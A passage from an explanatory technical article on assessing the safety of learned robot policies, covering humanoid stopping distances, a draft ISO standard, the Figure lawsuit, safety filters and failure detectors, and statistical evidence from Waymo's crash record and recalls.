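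Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from a broken beam to a standstill at about 1.1 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The 1.1-second figure uses the measured radio delay, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds for a message before it forces a stop. Using that limit instead raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 m. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which would close the gap between them faster.

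The team also cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot stayed upright every time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% per cut, whereas level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours.

The larger problem is that the safety function now includes the robot's walking controller, which may itself be a learned network, like Figure's System 0. Ding and colleagues could rate the light curtain and the safety controller with established methods, but nobody has determined how often the walking controller fails dangerously. The G1's computer also isn't safety-rated, so they don't claim a performance level for the complete system.

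For now, companies can keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them. A fence works if it is strong enough and the robot can't topple over it onto someone on the other side. The robot could also sit down before anyone comes near. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of the risk of falling, and many household tasks don't need legs.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

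A standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, is in development. According to ISO's proposal for it, existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

The draft applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have legs or wheels, with or without arms, and must be used in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It also excludes robots in homes, so it would not cover a household humanoid such as 1X's Neo, even when it walks by itself.

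In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). Drafts at this stage normally go through a wider vote and a final approval stage before publication. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into a workplace. Part 2 will matter at least as much for learned robots, because the danger depends heavily on the task and on who is nearby.

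### The lawsuit against Figure

The best-known allegations about humanoid safety come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

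CNBC's report, republished by Newsio (2025), says Gruendel warned Brett Adcock and the chief engineer that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* says Gruendel's complaint bases this claim on tests of Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW. CNBC also reported the complaint's claim that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

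If the force measurements are right, they show how badly the robot could hurt someone, but not how likely it is to do so. Many industrial arms could also fracture a skull, which is why they work behind fences. The allegation is more serious for a robot meant for homes, where there is no fence. It mainly concerns the robot's strength and the company's safety process, so it would matter even if a script, rather than a learned policy, moved the arm. The gash in the refrigerator could be evidence about the policy only if engineers traced the malfunction to the network rather than, for example, a faulty sensor or motor.

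### When the learned controller is at fault

Videos of humanoids losing control also leave the cause unclear. In February 2025, a Unitree humanoid at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. The video alone does not show whether the balance controller, a sensor or an operator caused the movement.

In another video from 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a hoist began to kick and flail violently. Cix Liv, who runs the robot-fighting company REK, said the team had started a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the motors and sensors may all have worked properly. A controller that learned to balance with the robot's feet on the floor would keep trying to correct a posture that no leg movement could change.

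This would be a failure of a learned policy, unlike the death of the worker who entered the die-casting robot's cell while the power was on. More training with the robot's feet off the ground might prevent it. A conventional safeguard might also work, such as pressure sensors in the feet that keep the motors off until the robot is standing on the ground.

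## Software that checks or overrides a learned policy

Pressure sensors in a robot's feet guard against one known type of failure in a learned controller, but engineers can't find the other types by reading the network. In a conventional program, they can find the line that closes the gripper and check when it runs, but a VLA has no such line. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa, and a single movement depends on a large share of them.

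Looking at the numbers inside the network doesn't help much either. A policy represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as "gripper closing next". When the researchers forced single features on in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the expected way in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, compared with at most 25% before they did so.

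Such features can help to explain a failure. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, the cause could be a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a decision to close too early. If the "closing next" feature is active but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, that suggests the second cause. But these features are labels for parts of the network's activity, not a complete set of rules that an engineer could check.

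*Formal verification* aims for a mathematical proof instead. For a set $X$ of possible inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, the proof has to show that

$$\pi(o) \in Y \quad \text{for every } o \in X.$$

Many networks consist of simple units that either pass a signal on or block it. With 300 such units there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, patterns of passing and blocking. Instead of checking each pattern, verification software calculates bounds on each layer's output, but the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer. The method works for small controllers, and it can sometimes show that tiny changes to one particular image won't change a larger network's output much. It can't come close to proving how a whole VLA will behave in any kitchen. Whatever the network's size, a proof would also need a mathematical definition of the inputs it covers, and nobody can write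 one for all images in which someone's hand is near a cup.

Engineers therefore often leave the policy unverified and check its commands instead. A *safety filter* changes or blocks a command that would break a stated safety condition.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many of the filters that researchers have added to VLAs use a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings, chosen so that the state is safe whenever $h(x) \ge 0$. For example, to keep a robot at least 0.3 m from a person, an engineer can set $h = d - 0.3$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres.

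Waiting until $h$ reaches zero would be too late, because the robot would still be moving. The filter therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\gamma$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. Among all commands $u$ that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

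Suppose a person stands still 0.8 m from the robot and the gain is 2 per second. Then $h = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ m, and since $\dot h$ is minus the approach speed, the robot may approach at no more than $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ m/s. At a distance of 0.5 m the limit is 0.4 m/s, and at 0.3 m it is zero. If the policy asks for 1.5 m/s towards the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the robot always moves at the limit, $h(t) = 0.5\,e^{-2t}$, which approaches zero but never falls below it.

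The same condition can require the robot to retreat. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 0.8 m away, $h$ would fall too fast even with the robot at rest, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s. At a distance of 0.3 m, it has to retreat as fast as the person walks, which an arm bolted to a table can do only briefly before it runs out of room.

The choice of gain depends on how hard the robot can brake. A robot moving at the speed limit must decelerate at $\gamma^2 h$, which is 2 m/s² in this example. With a gain of 10, the limit at the same distance would be 5 m/s and the required deceleration 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. A gain of 10 makes more sense for an arm passing 5 cm from a bottle, where the limit is 0.5 m/s and the required deceleration is 5 m/s².

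### What happens when the distance is wrong

The filter relies on an estimated distance. If the cameras overestimate it by 0.2 m, a person at 0.6 m appears to be at 0.8 m, and the filter allows 1.0 m/s when the correct limit is 0.6 m/s. The robot then stops 0.1 m from the person instead of 0.3 m. An overestimate of 0.3 m or more allows contact, and if the software doesn't detect the person, the filter doesn't limit the robot's speed.

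An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.2 m can raise the minimum distance to 0.5 m and restore the guarantee. A maker of certified laser scanners can state such a bound, but stating one is much harder for a neural network that has to find a glass on a cluttered table.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that its filter prevents collisions between the gripper and an obstacle if the software picks the right obstacle and encloses it completely in an ellipsoid. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure it. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and fits the ellipsoid around the rest. If some of the discarded points belonged to the obstacle, part of it sticks out of the ellipsoid and the proof no longer applies.

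Researchers have tested several such filters with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the simulated LIBERO tasks. The table gives averages over the tasks or conditions in each test.

| Test | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Task success, unfiltered | Task success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76% | 27% | 69% | 69% |
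| Agarwal, still and moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

In the first row, the filter raised task success as well as safety, because a carton that the robot knocks over may land on the object it has to pick up. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues note that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as high above the table, from which the policy doesn't recover. Here the filter itself causes the problem of unfamiliar situations that Ross and colleagues analysed.

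*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses moving obstacles. A filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, hardly helped, and the robot collided in 71% of attempts. The paper's own filter updates the position of every object at each step. It also needs to know which object the robot is supposed to touch, so that it can remove that object from its list of obstacles. It reads this from a part of the policy that responds to the object the arm is heading for. This takes less than a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the network it is meant to check. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter may remove that object from the list.

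Both of these filters protect only the end of the arm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, also covered the wrist and forearm, which can knock a glass off the table while the gripper reaches past it. The real arm made 3 contacts in 16 trials, down from 11. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 43%, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

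Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception. Agarwal's results suggest that better cameras would prevent only some of them. In a test with an obstacle that moved 30 cm, the collision rate was 22.4% when the filter used camera estimates of the obstacle's shape and motion, and 18.4% when it used the exact values. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximated how the arm's links move. When no command met all the conditions, the software carried out the policy's original command. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, which is better for an arm that is safe at rest.

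Agarwal's benchmark counts a collision as soon as the obstacle moves by a millimetre. The filter reduced the share of attempts in which the robot itself touched the obstacle from 53.9% to 13.2%. That is still more than one attempt in eight, whereas a safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is so large that these filters can't replace a fence or a certified sensor, though they are useful for protecting objects such as a glass on the table.

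A filter that corrects each movement in an action chunk separately can spoil the policy's plan. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts the whole chunk instead. In a test on a real robot, it guided the arm around a bottle, and the arm finished the task.

### Braking at the last safe moment

A barrier function slows the robot down early. *Reachability analysis* instead finds the latest moment at which the robot can still avoid danger. Working backwards from the states to avoid, it finds every state from which no command could keep the robot out of them.

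For a robot that moves straight towards a standing person and can brake at $a$ metres per second squared, this takes one line. The robot can still stop in time if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d - 0.3.$$

With $d = 0.8$ m and $a = 2$ m/s², the highest safe speed is 1.4 m/s, compared with 1.0 m/s under the barrier function above. This restricts the policy less, but the robot brakes at full force when it reaches the boundary.

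The calculation becomes impossible for a real arm with seven joints. Each joint has an angle and a speed, so a table with 100 values for each would need $100^{14} = 10^{28}$ entries, even without obstacles or people. Researchers therefore often train a network to approximate the answer. This makes the method usable, but safety then depends on another unverified network.

A more modest approach is to verify one simple action, such as braking, and always keep it available. The complex policy drives the robot. Before each command, a monitor checks whether the simple *backup controller* could still keep the robot safe afterwards, and if it couldn't, the backup takes over. Suppose the robot moves at constant speed for 50 milliseconds per command. The condition becomes

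$$0.05\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d - 0.3,$$

which allows 1.3 m/s at 0.8 m. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the braking and the distance measurement, but the policy can be as complicated as its developers like.

The method works only if a simple safe action exists. An arm can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid's backup would be its walking controller, whose dangerous failure rate nobody knows. The guarantee is also meaningful only if the backup is simpler than the policy. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a monitor that switches control from a small VLA to a stronger one when the estimated risk of failure is high. This may help the robot complete more tasks, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because the stronger policy is also a learned network.

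### Detecting a failure before it happens

A filter needs a safety condition that someone can write as a formula. *Failure detectors* work without one by monitoring the policy for signs that something is going wrong, then pausing the robot or calling a person.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two such signs. One is unusual activity inside the network. For the activity $f$ in its last layer, the detector calculates

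$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activity on the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how it varies. A deviation counts for more if it goes in a direction in which the training data hardly vary. The other sign is a change of plan. A policy that plans 50 movements and carries out 25 has 25 left over, which the detector can compare with the start of the next plan. If they keep disagreeing, the policy is probably lost.

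The two checks add about a millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes, and they need no examples of failure. But they miss failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, for example when it stops halfway or ignores the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone around people.

Every detector needs a threshold for its alarm, and *conformal prediction* is a common way to set one. The developer runs the robot until it has completed $n$ successful attempts and notes the highest failure score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, with

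$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful attempts and $\alpha = 20\%$, $k$ is 16. If the next successful attempt is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and only the top four places trigger an alarm. That is a 20% chance, whatever the scores mean or how they are distributed. With only five attempts and a limit of 10%, $k$ would be 6, so there is no usable threshold. *SAFE* (2025) applies the same principle to a threshold that changes during the task.

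The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. It also assumes that new attempts resemble earlier ones, which is least likely in an unfamiliar home.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the second gap matters. The researchers trained a small network to predict failures from a VLA's internal activity in simulated tasks and set the threshold for 20% false alarms. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent.

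| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts with a false alarm | 19% | 37% |
| Failures with a timely alarm | 73% | 62% |
| Failures missed or detected too late | 27% | 38% |

They also tried a method that limits both kinds of error and gives no threshold if the data can't support those limits. The requirements were at most 20% false alarms and timely alarms for at least 35% of failures. The method gave no threshold in seven of 14 runs. In the other seven, both limits held on familiar tasks. However, timely alarms for only 35% of failures is a low standard for a safety device.

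Even the detector's results on familiar tasks would be a burden in a warehouse. If a share $q$ of attempts fail, the detector catches a share $T$ of these failures, and it raises false alarms in a share $F$ of successful attempts, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{qT}{qT + (1-q)F}.$$

More than half of the simulated attempts failed, so most alarms were real. A packing robot with a 99% success rate has $q = 0.01$, and with $T = 0.73$ and $F = 0.19$, only 4% of its alarms would be real. At 165 items an hour, it would raise about 31 false alarms an hour and give timely warning of one real failure. If a helper needed 30 seconds to check each alarm, false alarms would take up 16 minutes an hour, about five times as long as rescuing the robot from its failures. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

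### How much warning the alarms give

An alarm helps only if there is time to act on it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that one detector's alarms came, on average, slightly before the failure began. An older detector, a version of SAFE, was late in three of four settings, and in one of them it was late by 27% of the length of the attempt. In a 30-second task, that would be about eight seconds after the failure began.

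Detectors may improve if they keep learning while in use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that such a detector raised early alarms in 48% of failing simulated attempts, compared with 39% for one that stopped learning. It also raised fewer early false alarms. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest successful attempt would have ended, so it could still come too late to prevent the failure.

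Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found a more basic problem with how researchers test detectors. In many tests, a successful attempt ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one runs until time is up. A timer that raises an alarm after a set time can therefore separate failures from successes without any camera. Li and colleagues compared such a timer with an established detector, FIPER, by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. The timer did as well or better on four of five tasks, and on one of them it scored 97% to FIPER's 71%.

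When the score also rewarded early alarms, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks, so FIPER detects something besides elapsed time. Podolinsky and colleagues' rule that an alarm must come before the mistake also removes much of the clock's advantage. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that such detectors usefully warn of a coming failure, or that acting on the alarms helps. In one of their own tests, camera images barely improved the prediction when the detector already had the robot's position and movements.

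### A plastic bowl on a hot stove

If a robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove, a distance filter will not stop it, and a failure detector may not flag it. Engineers call avoiding this kind of danger *semantic* safety, because the danger comes from what the objects are.

An engineer could add a rule that keeps plastic objects at least 20 cm from a hot stove. If the positions of the plastic and the stove are available, the software can enforce this rule with another barrier function. But it must also detect that the object is plastic and that the stove is on, which a camera image may not show. Other hazards, such as knives near children or bleach near food, would each need their own rule.

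Vision-language models have learned about many such dangers from web data, so developers use them to choose what a filter should protect. Hu and colleagues prompt the model for only one obstacle, so their filter leaves any others unprotected. In six of 624 simulated attempts, Agarwal's software gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and a working filter protected the wrong object.

Another option is to learn the safety condition from examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses dangers that are hard to define geometrically, such as spilling the contents of a bag. One learned filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to training with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". A filter trained this way can't distinguish the safer of two actions until a spill is almost unavoidable, which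 is too late to steer the robot away gently.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise semantic dangers, using situations based partly on hospital injury reports. Recognising a danger is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that a robot moves safely. A model may correctly answer that plastic melts on a hot stove, while a policy built on it still puts a plastic bowl on the stove because the bowl went there in training. Hostile instructions or images can also mislead such models.

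Speed is another limit. On Agarwal's computer, the barrier calculation took two milliseconds and ran for every command. The model that identified the hazard took more than a second and ran once, before the arm moved. Someone who reaches for the cup while the robot is pouring can have a hand under the kettle in less time than the model takes to run.

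## How much evidence would show that a learned robot is safe

Engineers can't prove that a large learned policy is safe, but they can measure how often a robot injures people. Serious injuries should be rare, and measuring the rate of a rare event takes a very long time.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a robot causes injuries at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, independently of one another. The probability that it injures nobody in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

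$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Figure 02 worked for about 1,250 hours over ten months at BMW. If we assume, hypothetically, that it injured nobody in that time, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on its injury rate of 3/1,250, or about one injury every 417 hours. Even that record could not rule out a rate of about five injuries in a working year of 2,000 hours.

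For a target of one serious injury per million hours, the rule requires three million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots that each work 6,000 hours a year would take five years to log them. The robots would also have to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. Robots that exactly meet the target have a 5% chance of completing three million hours without a serious injury, while robots that are ten times safer have a 74% chance. If one serious injury occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours, and after two it rises to 6.3 million.

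The assumptions behind the formula are easy to violate. Injuries are not independent if a faulty update reaches a hundred robots on the same night. The rate is not constant if the robot first works in an empty building and later alongside the day shift. Hours the robot spends fenced off from people provide almost no evidence about how often it would hit a person standing next to it. The count is also too low if people don't report their injuries.

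### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are the only learned machines with a public safety record long enough for this kind of statistical analysis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is nearly 14 million hours, about 11,000 times as long as Figure 02 worked at BMW.

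| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo plots its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, treating the human rate as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The other two are based on 183 and 80 crashes.

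The counts include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The improvement is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 compared with 169), which the car in front can't always prevent, however carefully it is driven.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Their first comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, as cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types. The reduction has hardly changed as the distance has grown 38-fold.

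Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion even now. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in areas where Waymo operates. That is one per 45 million miles, so at the human rate Waymo's cars would by now have been in about six fatal crashes. If they had been in only two, the upper bound on their rate would still be slightly above the human rate. Philip Koopman, a researcher on driverless vehicle safety, told The New Republic that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows how its cars compare on deaths (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*). Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to give a separate figure for fatalities.

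### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that addition, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the baseline would be about 74% instead of 82%.

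The weighting by area seems to matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, less than a fifth as many. Missing police reports explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the busy streets where its customers travel. Neither choice is wrong, but the San Francisco figure of 90% fewer injury crashes is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

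Teoh and colleagues used a different method to account for unreported crashes. They read company reports on 977 incidents involving several developers' driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. After excluding irrelevant incidents, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. The judgements are subjective and the mileage comes from Waymo, but two quite different methods both give much lower crash rates for the cars than for human drivers.

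The results agree less where there are few cases. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. In the smaller dataset, Waymo's cars hit or were hit by cyclists slightly more often than human drivers, but with only three such crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

Critics have raised several other objections to the baseline:

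- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbags have fallen just as much.
- **Older cars.** Human drivers often have older vehicles with fewer safety features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with recent models only and still found 90% fewer injury claims.
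- **Drunk and distracted drivers.** The average includes them, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that a rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.
- **Professional drivers.** A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans argued that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *“Man bites dog” comes for robotaxis*, objects that one crash makes up a third of its statistical case. In that crash, a speeding Tesla killed someone in a line of stopped cars, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo.

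If the New York comparison rests on three crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The data would then be too weak to support the report's conclusion that Waymo is worse than professional drivers, or the opposite conclusion.

### What an update does to old evidence

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 cars (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

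Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, so the software update may have had some effect even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Checking this would require the number of encounters with school buses before and after the update. Even the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. But the update did not end the problem, and the problem did not show up in crash rates, because a car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody.

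A second case involves a new place rather than new software. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, although The Machine Record gives 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The company's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good record there was little evidence about how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

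Strictly speaking, each software version needs its own safety record. Waymo pools data from all versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. But its fleet is now large enough to build a new record fairly quickly. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, 14 million miles without one would show that a new version does better than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total in its four oldest cities at 170.7 million miles by December 2025. By June it was 262.7 million, so the fleet drives 14 million miles in those cities alone in about four weeks. The hundred robots in the earlier example would have to work another five years after every update.

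Developers therefore want to reuse old evidence, and some of it does carry over. If an update changes only the policy, the old measurements of the arm's braking distance remain valid, and so do the tests of the fence and the emergency stop. The injury record of the policy itself is harder to reuse. One simple approach is to count only a fraction $w$ of the old hours:

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}}.$$

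With three million old hours without a serious injury, no new hours and $w = 0.2$, the upper bound rises from one to five serious injuries per million hours. Engineers have to justify their choice of $w$, because the formula doesn't supply it. A high value may be reasonable for a small correction to the grip if thousands of recorded scenes show no other change in behaviour. If a robot that used to fold towels starts chopping vegetables, $w$ should be close to zero. At a new site, $w$ depends on the floor, the lighting and, above all, how close people come to the robot.

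### No mileage for household chores

Miles are a convenient unit of exposure for road safety, but hours of robot work are much less uniform. A household robot may spend one hour on its charger and the next carrying soup past a toddler. Even for a tote-carrying robot, an hour in a quiet aisle is much less risky than an hour during a shift change. Hours in which the robot moves within reach of a person would be a better unit, but companies don't publish them.

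A human baseline is also hard to find. Hospitals record serious burns, but nobody records how many kettles people pour. Workplaces keep injury statistics, but a person who carries totes mostly injures their own back, while a robot doing the same job can injure only other people. A fair comparison would have to count both the strains the robot prevents and the injuries it causes.

A robot may also do many tasks, and if each of 50 household chores needed its own three million hours, the total would be 150 million. Pooling the hours across chores gives a valid average only while the mix of chores stays the same. Even then, many safe hours of tidying toys could make the average look safe when the robot handles knives dangerously.

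Car companies have to report crashes of their driverless vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, but even these have serious gaps. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, often working from partly redacted descriptions. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for companies that don't publish it. They can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every company that files reports. An unusually large share of rear-end collisions is worth investigating, but a company with a normal mix could still have ten times its rivals' crash rate.

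Robot researchers have less data. The Ohio injury claims, for example, include neither a risk per robot nor a separate count for learned policies. When a home robot pinches a finger or drops a pan, the manufacturer may be the only one outside the household to find out.

### Evidence that doesn't wait for injuries

*Scenario tests* deliberately create the dangerous situation. A tester might move a dummy hand towards the cup while the robot pours hot water, and repeat this 300 times with different cups and angles. The rule of three also applies to trials, so 300 trials without a scald put the upper bound on the chance of a scald at 1% per trial. If a hand gets in the way once in 1,000 hours of normal use, this bound corresponds to at most one scald per 100,000 hours, and the tests might take only a week. But the result covers only situations somebody thought of, and it depends on how well the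 dummy imitates a person.

Waymo has used past accidents to choose its scenarios. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Simulation can also estimate an overall failure rate. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes of ordinary simulated traffic with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so the test left out any errors from its cameras. Developers have to check a simulator by running the same situations in reality and comparing measurements such as stopping distances, near misses and falls. For robots, this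 works better for walking than for handling cloth or liquids.

*Near misses* are far more common than injuries. Suppose that a robot has one near miss per 1,000 hours and one injury for every 200 near misses. The injury rate would be one per 200,000 hours, and a fleet's operator would notice a doubling of near misses long before a doubling of injuries. Events such as the school bus incidents therefore deserve attention even though most of them harm nobody. However, nobody knows the ratio of near misses to injuries for a new kind of robot, and an update may change it.

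With *staged release*, a developer starts with few robots in easy conditions and expands only if the results are good. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and the company added other cities during that period. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* notes that people had criticised Waymo for expanding more slowly than its competitors, and that the company later looked smarter for it.

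Staged release limits harm but does not remove the risk. After $n$ hours without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is $3/n$ per hour, so the next $n$ hours could bring an average of up to three injuries, whether $n$ is a thousand or a million. Developers therefore need to monitor each new stage and be able to stop the fleet quickly.

### A safety case for carrying totes

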